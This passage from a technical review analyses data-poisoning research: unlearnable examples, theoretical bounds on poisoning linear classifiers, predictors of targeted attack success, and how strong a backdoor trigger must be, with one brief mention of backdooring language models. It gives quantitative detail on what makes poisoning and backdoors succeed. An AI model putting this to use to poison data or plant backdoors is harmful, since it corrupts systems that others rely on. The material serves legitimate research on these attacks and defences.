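Small changes in feature space are hard to produce with pictures. Lu and colleagues find this surprising because adversarial attacks move features a long way with tiny pixel changes, but those attacks only have to get the features across a boundary, while feature matching has to hit 512 or 2,048 target values at once. Some targets may also be impossible to match. The features of a standard ResNet are averages of ReLU outputs, which can't be negative, so no picture can match a target with a negative value. The distance between points in feature space is therefore of little use for judging an attack unless acceptable pictures can produce those features.

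### Useful features in a poisoned encoder

For victims trained from scratch, retraining only the last layer tests whether the encoder learned useful features. If accuracy recovers, the encoder contains useful features that the old last layer did not use. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran this test in their 2023 paper, which also reported the noise that no linear classifier can separate. They trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, saved the model after each epoch, then froze each saved encoder and fitted a new linear head on 5,000 clean images.

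| Training data | Original head | New head, best saved encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None (random encoder) | – | 35.97% |
| TAP | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| Random patches | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| EM, separate noise per picture | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| EM, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 34.09% |

TAP mainly damages the head. The encoder kept improving during training, and a new head recovered 62 of the 86 accuracy points lost relative to clean training. This fits the earlier relabelling result, since a new head can attach TAP's misplaced features to the right classes.

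EM damages the encoder more. The encoder's features were barely better than an untrained network's, and slightly worse when EM used one pattern per class. Autoregressive noise and the random patterns fall between these cases, because the encoder learned useful features in the first epochs and later lost them, so a scraper who kept only the final network would recover much less than the table shows.

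Zero spread doesn't determine which part of the network the poison damages. One fixed random pattern per class and one fixed EM pattern per class are equally compact, but accuracy with the best encoder was 66.79% for the random patterns and 34.09% for the EM patterns. With the original heads, accuracy was 10.03% and 14.49%, so this difference can't be inferred from the original heads' accuracy.

How the damage divides between head and encoder also depends on the architecture. Autoregressive noise left GoogLeNet with worse features than an untrained copy (40.12% against 48.08%), while a vision transformer's features improved by at least seven points under every poison. In contrastive learning, a clean head helped against TAP but hardly against TUE.

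Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that unlearnable data may not protect privacy, since the encoder can still learn from it. This conclusion is reasonable for TAP, but it is doubtful that a scraper gains much in practice. Liu and colleagues' networks did about as well or better when trained from scratch on 5,000 clean pictures, so the scraper could probably match TAP's 69.99% by discarding the poisoned ones.

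Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, also find that TAP victims keep learning. They measure how much a small perturbation to one layer's weights can change the training loss, and count the layer's weights as "learnable" when the change is large. Their Unlearnable Distance is the average count in the poisoned network divided by the count in a clean one. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.187 for EM and 1.639 for TAP, although the two victims had similar accuracies of 26.52% and 29.85%.

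This measure doesn't establish that the changing weights encode anything useful. Adversarial training should raise the value for EM, since it restores most of the accuracy, but the value fell to 0.120. In comparing architectures, Ye and colleagues also seem to have mistakenly divided every network's counts for TAP and the one-pixel shortcut by ResNet-18's clean count. Dividing TAP's counts by each network's own clean count gives about 1.6 for ResNet-18, 6.0 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for a vision transformer, which removes the reported decline with model complexity.

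### Training on other tasks

A pattern that predicts a picture's class needn't predict how far away each object is. Ye and colleagues tested this by training one shared ResNet encoder on the Taskonomy dataset to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate depth and segment images. EM, autoregressive noise and the one-pixel shortcut had little effect on performance, even though all three can ruin an ordinary classifier.

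Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between tasks, because noise that lowers one task's loss may leave another's unchanged or even raise it. Another, simpler reason may be that the shortcut doesn't solve depth estimation, so the shared encoder still has to learn about the picture's content, and the classification head can use those features too. One could test this by training the encoder on the same poisoned pictures, once for classification alone and once for classification plus depth.

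Poison made for classification can also affect segmentation, the task of labelling the object at every pixel. Li and colleagues added BAIT noise crafted on CIFAR-10 to Pascal VOC, a segmentation dataset. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 80.9% to 40.0% for aeroplanes and from 84.4% to 60.4% for birds, but rose from 35.6% to 49.0% for bicycles. UnSeg, an attack designed for segmentation, lowered the bicycle score to 16.4% and did more damage than BAIT on all five reported classes.

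## How the clean data's own geometry limits poisoning

A pretrained encoder can protect a victim because it already separates the real classes. Some datasets have well-separated classes without an encoder, and even a linear classifier trained on them is hard to poison. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why the same attacks ruin linear classifiers on some datasets and barely affect them on others. Their poisoner adds a few new points without changing the existing training examples, as in Lu and colleagues' attacks on frozen encoders.

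### What the poisoner may do

There are two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The classifier computes a score wᵀx + b and predicts its sign. The victim chooses w and b to minimise the average hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y(wᵀx + b)),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The loss on a misclassified point grows steadily with its distance from the boundary.

The poisoner knows the clean data and the victim's training method, and may add points amounting to a share ε of the clean data, usually 3%. The poisoner chooses their features and labels, but every point must lie in a permitted set C. For pictures, C might contain everything with pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimal attack is the distribution μₚ of poison points in C that

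maximises the error of h on clean data,
where h minimises L(h; clean data) + ε · L(h; μₚ).

Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal attack can always use its full budget of poisoning points. An attack that weakens as it adds points therefore can't be optimal. Several of the attacks they tested weakened this way on Enron, a set of emails for training spam filters.

### One feature and two bell curves

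The exact theory covers a single feature x. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means −m and +m and the same standard deviation σ. The weight w is either +1 or −1, and the poison points must lie between −u and u.

The proof shows that the poisoner needs only two kinds of point, those at −u labelled +1 and those at u labelled −1. Both lie at the edge of the permitted range with the wrong label. A misclassified point has the same effect on b wherever it lies, but its loss grows with distance, so points at the edge increase the victim's loss most.

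If the poison is costly enough, the victim does best to flip w from +1 to −1, which reverses its predictions. With w = +1, the average loss on the poison points is 1 + u. With w = −1, the victim loses nothing on them but much more on the clean data. Flipping therefore pays when

ε(1 + u) ≥ L₋ − L₊,

where L₊ and L₋ are the lowest clean losses with w = +1 and w = −1.

If the poisoner can't meet this condition, the best remaining attack puts all the poison at one end. This shifts the boundary by a distance s, until the clean points near the boundary push back equally hard:

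½Φ((s − m + 1)/σ) − ½Φ((−s − m + 1)/σ) = ε,

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

With σ = 1, m = 2 and ε = 3%, the clean loss is 0.083 with the correct sign and 3.000 with the wrong one, so flipping the sign requires 0.03(1 + u) ≥ 2.917, or u of at least 96. If the feature only ranges from −5 to 5, flipping would reduce the poison's contribution to the victim's loss by just 0.18, so the poisoner can only shift the boundary, by s = 0.124. The error rises to Φ(−1.876) = 3.03% in one class and falls to Φ(−2.124) = 1.68% in the other, for an average of 2.36%, compared with 2.28% before the attack. The table repeats the calculation for other means.

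| Class means | Clean error | Error after a shift | u needed to flip w | Error after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 30.85% | 30.92% | 27 | 69.1% |
| ±2 | 2.28% | 2.36% | 96 | 97.7% |
| ±3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 132 | 99.9% |

Greater separation between the classes makes a flip harder to achieve but more damaging if it happens. Without a flip, the final error stays low when the classes are far apart. But the increase in error gets slightly larger from row to row, because fewer clean points lie near the boundary to hold it in place. This conflicts with Suya and colleagues' remark that separation makes it harder to add errors by moving the boundary.

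The simulations support that remark better than the theorem does. When w could take any value, extreme poison points made the victim shrink w, which left even well-separated classes with small margins. Every distribution became more vulnerable once u was large enough, and the error increased more for poorly separated classes.

### The bound for many features

With many features, Suya and colleagues project everything onto w_c, the weights of the classifier trained on clean data. They define three quantities:

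- Sep is the distance between the two class means of w_cᵀx.
- SD is the standard deviation of w_cᵀx within the classes.
- Size is the range of w_cᵀx over the permitted set C.

For the hinge loss, their general theorem then says that

clean error after the optimal attack ≤ L(h_c; clean data) + ε(1 + Size),

where h_c is the classifier trained on clean data. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error can't exceed the clean loss. Adding the loss on the poison can only make the total larger. The victim chose its classifier because it had the lowest total, so h_c must do at least as badly on the same data. Finally, h_c can't lose more than 1 + Size on any permitted point, provided that its boundary passes through C.

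A large Sep and a small SD usually make the first term small, and a small Size limits the second. The bound is loose. In the worked case with u = 5, Size is 10 and the bound is 41%, while the true value is 2.36%. Because it is only an upper bound, a high value doesn't prove that a dataset is vulnerable.

The ratio Sep/SD is roughly the inverse of the Classwise Separability Discriminant (CSD), but measured only along the direction the classifier uses. It therefore isn't affected by scatter that doesn't make the classes harder to separate, such as the brightness differences in the two-pixel example.

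### Do the measures explain which datasets resist?

Suya and colleagues ran four leading attacks on several datasets with 3% poison. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the results for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the hinge loss. Each MNIST row covers a pair of handwritten digits, Adult contains census records, and Dogfish contains pictures of dogs and fish. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary.

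| Dataset | Clean error | Increase, in points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The rank correlation between Sep/SD and the increase in error is about −0.81, though two of the seven datasets are nearly the same. Sep/Size helps explain Dogfish, which has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST 4–9 even though its error increases slightly more. Logistic regression gave a similar pattern.

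Clean error is a poor guide to how much poisoning will increase error, since Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error and the largest increase. If the scores followed normal distributions, its Sep/SD of 1.18 would mean a clean error of about 28%, but the actual figure is 0.2%. Presumably most emails lie just on the correct side of the boundary while a few lie far away, which inflates SD. For Enron, the measure therefore seems to reflect thin margins more than overlapping classes.

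Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues calculated the measures on correctly classified test points. On all test points, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although poisoning raises Adult's error only a tenth as much as Enron's. They argue that error can only increase through points that were classified correctly before poisoning. That is reasonable, but excluding the misclassified points removes a fifth of the dataset, including the points where the classes overlap.

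The Dogfish result also depends on which pictures are counted. The figure of 7.9 points covers both training and test pictures. On the test pictures alone, the error reached 31.8%, about as high as on Enron. Suya and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the poisoner had access to a small test set.

### Changing the geometry of one dataset

Comparisons between datasets can't establish a cause, so Suya and colleagues also altered MNIST 1–7. They let the poison points exceed the normal pixel range of 0 to 1, which changes Size but not the clean data. Separately, they replaced many of the points farthest from the boundary with copies of those nearest to it.

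| Change to MNIST 1–7 | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Poison values up to 2 | 6.25 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| Poison values up to 10 | 6.25 | 0.02 | 15.6 |
| 30% of points moved near the boundary | 4.55 | 0.12 | 8.1 |

A larger permitted set clearly makes the attack stronger. The last change lowered both Sep/SD and Sep/Size, so Suya and colleagues treat it as preliminary. But it had the same Sep/Size as the second row and increased the error more than twice as much, which suggests that Sep/SD has its own effect.

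Filtering out extreme points also shrinks the set of permitted poison points. With 10% poison on MNIST 1–7, this defence cut the increase in error from 7.7 points to 1.0. On Enron, with the usual 3%, it cut the increase only from 31.9 points to 25.6, even though Sep/Size rose from 0.01 to 0.11. Sep/SD stayed at 1.18, so limiting the poison may not be enough when the clean classes have thin margins.

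### Features from a neural encoder

Suya and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from a LeNet encoder and from ResNet-18 encoders saved at different stages of training. Better encoders gave higher values of both measures and smaller increases in error. Each measure had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error. When the encoders had not been trained on trucks or ships, the correlations were −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

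Since the two measures rose together, this experiment doesn't show which of them matters. It also let the poisoner use any feature vector within the range of the clean features, whereas Lu and colleagues found that often no acceptable picture produces the features a poisoner wants.

The measures don't carry over between different architectures. CIFAR-10 in ResNet-18 has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST with all ten digits in a small convolutional network (6.36 compared with 4.58), and a higher Sep/Size (0.24 compared with 0.10). Yet published attacks with 3% poison raised error by 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 points on MNIST, although CIFAR-10's higher values should make it the safer dataset.

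### Unknown attacks and very high dimensions

A dataset that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. For MNIST 1–7, the total error under the best attack was 3.6%, while an approximate upper bound on the error any attack could cause was 20.1%. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) rewrites the poisoner's problem so that a solver can compute much tighter upper bounds, but certifying any attack as optimal remained difficult. For attacks on a single test point, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that calculating a dataset's exact robustness is NP-complete even with linear classifiers, and therefore computes lower and upper bounds instead.

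Clean data may also lose their protective effect when a model has enough parameters. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) considers linear and logistic regression with defences that limit the influence of unusual gradients. With H honest points, P poisoned ones and D parameters, it proves that poisoners can steer the model wherever they like once D ≥ 169H²/P². If P is 3% of H, the threshold is about 188,000 parameters. The result holds however the honest points are labelled, but it assumes that their features scatter equally in all directions, which rules out the separate clusters that protect MNIST 1–7.

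### From datasets to single test points

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, counted how many poison points it took to make a linear classifier get at least half of a targeted group within a dataset wrong. In two-dimensional synthetic data with overlapping classes, nearly every group was easy to attack. When the classes were well separated, how easy a group was to attack depended more on its position.

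The difference in clean loss between the normal classifier and one that misclassifies the group was a good predictor of how easy the group was to attack. Groups with a small difference were much easier to attack, and this relation also held on the Adult dataset. The one-feature theory has the same logic, since the poison there has to outweigh L₋ − L₊.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a more general limit for individual test points. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a point correctly, then no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. A typical image from a well-separated class should need few clean examples, so misclassifying it should take more poison. Suya and colleagues caution that the conjecture may overstate how effective attacks are against a whole test set, because the same poison points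 have to work against every test point. The value of n is usually unknown.

### Predicting which pictures are easy to poison

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested ways to predict poisoning success without running an attack. In their setup, the attacker slightly perturbs 1% of the training pictures, keeping the correct labels, to make the trained classifier assign one chosen test picture to a chosen wrong class. The main attack, gradient matching, perturbs the training pictures so that training on them changes the weights much as training on the test picture with the wrong label would.

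The first experiment targeted 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes over eight training runs. The average success rate was 78.94%, but it varied widely between combinations of picture and wrong class. The attack succeeded in every run for 58.67% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.44%.

Their simplest predictor is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of checks during clean training in which networks classify the picture correctly:

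EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘ,ₙ(x) = y},

where fₘ,ₙ is network m after epoch n. For CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks for 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 checks per picture. If the true label is unknown, the share of the most frequent prediction can replace EPA.

EPA is the same for every wrong class, so Xu and colleagues add two measures that depend on the wrong class y′. The poisoning distance is the smallest single training step that makes a clean network with weights θ predict y′ for the picture:

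min{η > 0 : f(x; θ − η∇L(f(x; θ), y′)) = y′}.

The budget bound τ starts from the weights θ′ that this step produces. Clean data push the network away from θ′, and each poisoned example can counter only a limited amount of that push. The poisoned share must therefore be at least

τ = max(0, ⟨θ′, ∇L(clean data; θ′)⟩ / K),

where K depends only on the number of classes.

The EPA test used the 50 pictures with the highest EPA values and the 50 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class. Each picture was attacked eight times for each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 72,000 attacks. The table shows success rates from this experiment and some smaller ones. Bullseye Polytope is another targeted attack.

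| Experiment | High EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes, ResNet-18, 1% poison | 47.28% | 93.83% |
| Dogs, ResNet-18, 1% poison | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Dogs, ResNet-18, 0.1% poison | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| Frozen encoder, Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |
| VGG-13, wrong class "bird" | 21.9% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-16, 0.05% poison | 65.6% | 25.0% |

Clean networks already misclassify some of the low-EPA pictures, so some attacks succeed without any poisoning. Xu and colleagues removed such cases from a later analysis but don't mention doing so for the main comparison. A network can predict only one of the nine wrong classes for each picture, so these cases could explain at most 11 points of the 47-point gap for aeroplanes.

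Comparing the extremes also makes EPA look more useful than it is for ordinary pictures. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane pictures, its correlation with the success rate was only −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope, or about 2% and 26% of the variance. Gradient matching often has a 100% success rate, so there may be little variation to predict. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the relation reversed for one of the wrong classes. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, as each class has only 500 training pictures.

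The other two measures are moderately good at identifying the easier wrong class. For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong classes with the highest and lowest success rates. The poisoning distance and τ each ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten true classes, though the differences were small relative to the variation between pictures. τ is of little use as a practical limit. Its averages in this comparison were between 0.04% and 0.34%, and many attacks failed even though the poisoner used 1%.

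EPA probably reflects a picture's distance from the boundary relative to how much the boundary moves between training runs. That would make it a rough counterpart of Sep/SD for single pictures, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure spread or distance.

### Why the same ratio can protect or harm

A linear victim model gives weight to any feature that separates the training classes well, whether the feature is real or planted. In the table, the strong shortcut from the two-class Gaussian model stays fixed, with its weight of 100, while the real classes become more compact and their means stay at ±1.

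| Deviation of the real feature | Its weight | Clean accuracy without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 84.1% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 97.7% | 77.1% |
| 0.2 | 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The shortcut is equally compact in every row, but it does almost no harm when the real classes are compact too. The optimal poison for flipping w follows the same principle, forming two clusters with no spread and reversed labels, as far apart as the permitted set allows.

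When an attacker adds only 3% poisoned points, nearly all the training data are still clean, and a classifier that fits the poison has a higher loss on those data. The increase is larger when the clean classes are well separated. With unlearnable examples, the attacker perturbs every image and keeps its correct label, so the classifier can rely on the shortcut without increasing its training loss. An injection attack can use only a few points but may place them far from the clean data, while an unlearnable example must stay within a few pixel levels of the original.

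Clean separation helps a model against unlearnable examples only if the model already has the right features, as the pretrained networks did. A ResNet-18 can learn such features from clean CIFAR-10, where it separates the classes about as well as a linear classifier separates the digits 1 and 7, measured by Sep/SD. But the same architecture reaches less than 25% accuracy when trained from scratch with error-minimising noise on every picture.

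## Backdoor triggers and their separation from clean features

A backdoor poisoner usually alters only a small share of the training set and wants clean accuracy to stay high. In most attacks, the poisoner relabels the images that carry the trigger as a chosen target class.

### Triggers as shortcuts

A backdoor trigger is a shortcut because the network can predict the label more easily from it than from a picture's content. Unlike the perturbations in unlearnable examples, the trigger is absent from most training pictures, so the network still has to learn content to classify them. Similarly, when a share of the data is left clean, the network recovers most of the accuracy lost to unlearnable examples.

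A backdoor trigger can work with little dependence on the rest of the picture. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) put a small patch on CIFAR-10 pictures from a single class and labelled them as the target class. The trained models assigned 92.16% of patched test pictures from that class to the target, and 54.27% of those from the other classes, although no training pictures from those classes had carried the patch. Clean accuracy was 91.84%, against 91.61% for unpoisoned models. Some triggers depend more on content. With two attacks that warp the picture slightly or reduce its colour depth, the figure for other classes was below 4%.

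Natural features can act like backdoor triggers. If many horse photographs carried one photographer's watermark, a network might learn to classify any image with that watermark as a horse. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without any knowledge of what natural images look like, a defender can't distinguish a trigger from features already in the data. Its detection method therefore assumes that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model's predictions, and removes the training examples that contain it. If a natural feature had a stronger effect than the trigger, the method would remove the wrong examples.

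### A Gaussian model of a backdoor

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how strong a trigger must be when the poisoner can alter only a given share of the data. Their model has a source class labelled +1 and a target class labelled −1. The classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The poisoner takes a share π of the source class, adds αv to each example and changes its label to −1. Here v is a direction of length one and α is the trigger's strength. The training data then form three clusters:

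| Cluster | Mean | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | μ | +1 | (1 − π)/2 |
| Clean target | −μ | −1 | 1/2 |
| Poisoned | μ + αv | −1 | π/2 |

The victim predicts the sign of

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c,

with w, β and c chosen to minimise the squared error. The first term is an ordinary linear score. The second grows with the distance of x from zero along a direction u, so it can act as a trigger detector. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear model, in which β is zero, with a "feature-learning" model, in which u is the direction most sensitive to the trigger.

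Three numbers describe the geometry:

S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), ρ = μᵀΣ⁻¹v / (ST).

S measures how far the class means lie from zero, relative to the spread within each class. T measures the size of a trigger of strength 1, relative to the same spread. The alignment ρ is the cosine of the angle between the class signal and the trigger, after rescaling every direction by its spread.

Alignment matters even before poisoning. A clean model misclassifies a triggered source image with probability Φ(−S − αTρ). With S = 1.5 and αT = 5, this is 6.7% for ρ = 0 but 84% for ρ = −0.5, because the trigger then points towards the target class. Such a trigger is an adversarial perturbation and works without a backdoor, so the formulas below assume ρ = 0.

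The covariance determines T. If the clean data vary independently along v with standard deviation s, then T = 1/s, so a trigger of fixed size is more effective where clean pictures vary less. The two-class model of unlearnable examples leads to the same conclusion. Seddik and Seddik write that large within-class variance along a direction makes a trigger of fixed size more effective, but their formula contradicts this.

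When π is very small and α is large, the results are

clean accuracy = Φ(S),
attack success rate = Φ(−S + F(1 + 2S²)/S),

where F rises from 0 to 1 as the poison gets stronger:

linear model: F = e/(e + 2), with e = πα²T²;
feature-learning model: F = q/(q + 4), with q = πα⁴T⁴.

The exponents come from how each model responds to the poison. While the poison is weak, the linear model gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to πα. A triggered test picture lies a distance α along that direction, so its score moves in proportion to πα². In the feature-learning model, β is proportional to πα² and multiplies the square of the distance, so the score moves in proportion to πα⁴.

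Clean accuracy barely changes because the poison raises accuracy on one clean class by about as much as it lowers accuracy on the other. Average clean accuracy changes only by an amount proportional to π².

### The model with numbers

Take S = 1.5, T = 1, ρ = 0 and α = 5, and let the poisoner alter 1% of the source class. Clean accuracy is Φ(1.5), or about 93%, and (1 + 2S²)/S is 5.5/1.5 ≈ 3.67. For the linear model,

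e = 0.01 · 5² = 0.25, so F = 0.25/2.25 ≈ 0.11,
attack success rate = Φ(−1.5 + 3.67 · 0.11) = Φ(−1.09) ≈ 14%.

For the feature-learning model,

q = 0.01 · 5⁴ = 6.25, so F = 6.25/10.25 ≈ 0.61,
attack success rate = Φ(−1.5 + 3.67 · 0.61) = Φ(0.74) ≈ 77%.

These formulas are approximations. The paper's exact expressions also give 14% for the linear model, but about 68% for the feature-learning model. The next table uses the exact expressions and changes only how much the clean data vary along the trigger. Clean accuracy stays at about 93% throughout.

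| Deviation of clean data along the trigger | T | Success, linear | Success, feature-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 9% | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 14% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 94% |

The same trigger goes from nearly useless to highly effective as the data around it become less variable. But when only a very small share of the data is poisoned, even an infinitely strong trigger has a success rate limited to Φ((1 + S²)/S), or 98.5% here, because some source pictures lie too far on the correct side of the boundary.

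If the poisoner alters a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong to achieve the same success rate against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the feature-learning model.

### How far the experiments support the theory

Seddik and Seddik tested these scaling laws with means and covariances estimated from pairs of image classes, such as ships and birds in CIFAR-10, across three datasets. The required trigger strength followed the predicted curves closely. But they drew the training points from Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances, so the agreement isn't evidence that real images behave like Gaussian data.

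On MNIST digits with 1% poison and α = 1, the backdoor attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% of the time in the linear setting. Clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, although it should be the same under the theory. The models must therefore have differed in more than their ability to detect the trigger. A better comparison used one neural network trained in two ways, with its features either nearly frozen or free to change. The network that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every tested share of poisoned data.

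The paper also connects its theory to a finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the training set. The theory explains this only in part, because it still implies that larger datasets need stronger triggers. If the dataset grows a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the poisoned fraction π falls to a hundredth of its original value and the trigger must become 3.2 times as strong.

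### The Trigger Separability Index

With more than two classes, a trigger has to raise the target class's score above the scores of all other classes. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a universal backdoor with a separate trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They propose the Trigger Separability Index (TSI) to measure how consistently a trigger favours its target.

Let g(x) be the victim's features and wₖ the weights that its head gives to class k. For target class j with trigger δⱼ, the definition has three steps:

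1. Average the change in features over clean pictures: vⱼ = average of g(x + δⱼ) − g(x).
2. For every other class k, compute how much this change raises the target's score relative to class k's: Δⱼₖ = (wⱼ − wₖ)ᵀvⱼ.
3. Divide the mean of these values over all k by their standard deviation.

Suppose the trigger gains 4, 5 and 6 points on three rival classes. The mean gain is 5, the standard deviation is 0.82 and the TSI is 6.1. If it instead gains 0, 5 and 10 points, the mean is still 5 but the TSI is only 1.2, because the trigger gains nothing on one rival class.

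Lin and colleagues varied two settings. One is how widely the method links the triggers of similar classes when it creates them. The other is the minimum PSNR, where higher values mean a fainter trigger. All results are for a 0.62% poison rate, or eight pictures per class. (One caption says 0.062%, but another table gives the same 91.3% at 0.62%.)

| Minimum PSNR | No links: TSI | Success | Moderate links: TSI | Success | Wide links: TSI | Success |
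|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 4.87 | 83.9% | 6.50 | 93.1% | 5.88 | 82.9% |
| 28 | 4.27 | 62.6% | 6.36 | 92.0% | 5.82 | 81.5% |
| 30 | 2.69 | 15.1% | 6.19 | 91.3% | 3.42 | 77.6% |
| 32 | 1.20 | 1.7% | 6.48 | 83.4% | 5.53 | 72.5% |
| 34 | 0.48 | 1.1% | 6.21 | 82.0% | 5.30 | 72.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 69.2% and 69.9% in every setting, compared with 69.71% for a clean model, so even a thousand triggers did not displace the real features.

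Across the 15 settings, the correlation between TSI and attack success is about 0.93. Much of this correlation comes from the three no-link settings where the attack failed, and without them it is 0.65. With moderate links, making the trigger fainter cut attack success from 93.1% to 82.0%, while the TSI hardly changed. With wide links, the setting with the lowest TSI had a higher success rate than two settings with much higher TSIs.

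The paper tries to turn the index into a guarantee. If the gains Δⱼₖ follow a distribution with thin tails, then for K classes

attack success rate ≥ 1 − (K − 1)exp(−TSI²/2).

At a TSI of 6.19 and K = 1,000, the predicted success rate is above 99.99%, but the measured rate was 91.3%. One reason is that the index ignores the picture's class scores before the trigger is added. If a dog picture scores 8 points higher for "dog" than for the target class and the trigger narrows that gap by 6, the gain is positive but the classifier still labels the picture a dog. Like CSD, the ratio also ignores the size of the trigger's effect, although a weaker trigger will change fewer predictions.

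Like other measures taken in the trained victim's features, a high TSI may simply be a result of the attack working. To test whether TSI predicts success, one could compute it on a surrogate before training the victim. Lin and colleagues' results vary enough within one model for this test, since 643 of the 1,000 targets had success rates of at least 95% and 45 had rates below 50%. One could check whether each target's TSI on the surrogate predicted which of these groups it fell into.

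### Overlap with the target class at different depths

A high TSI means that a trigger moves images towards the target class's side of the decision boundary. It doesn't measure whether they end up among the target's clean images or in a separate region that the classification head also assigns to that class. Yang and colleagues measured this for eight attacks on CIFAR-10.

They first learned a mask for each class that selects the features the network needs to recognise it. They then took the average cosine similarity between pictures from other classes that carried the trigger and clean pictures of the target class, using the masked features and counting negative values as zero. The table shows this overlap at four of the network's layers. The last two columns give comparison values for the deepest layer: the overlap of clean target pictures with each other, and the overlap of source pictures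 without the trigger with target pictures. (The paper doesn't name the layer for the latter, but its baselines match those for layer 17.)

| Trigger | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | Target with target | Source without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Faint chessboard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| One pixel | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
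| Blended patch | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Label-consistent | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Input-aware (IAD) | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Reduced colour depth (Bpp) | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

Images with a trigger are never more similar to the target class's own images than those images are to each other. Yang and colleagues add that the triggered images' similarity to the target class falls in the deeper layers for all attacks except IAD and Bpp. WaNet fits this description only at layer 17, since its similarity rises until layer 13. The trend is clearer relative to the similarity among the target class's own images, which also changes with depth. For the BadNets patch, similarity to the target class falls from 83% of that baseline at layer 5 to 57% at layer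 17.

The last column suggests that triggers can work in two ways. In the first six rows, adding the trigger leaves the overlap with the target class unchanged or slightly lower. These networks seem to assign the target label based on features of the trigger itself, without representing the image as more like the target class. With IAD and Bpp, the overlap more than doubles, so those triggers seem to activate some of the target class's real features.

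A trigger with low overlap can still require a high poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues searched for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack had a high success rate. In attacks that mapped all other classes to one target class, the blended patch required poisoning 5% of the training data and the BadNets patch only 0.1%, although the blended patch had the lower overlap. Both patches cover 3 × 3 pixels, but the blended one is fainter. This fits the Gaussian theory, in which success depends on the trigger's strength as well as its direction.

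### Why separation can expose a backdoor

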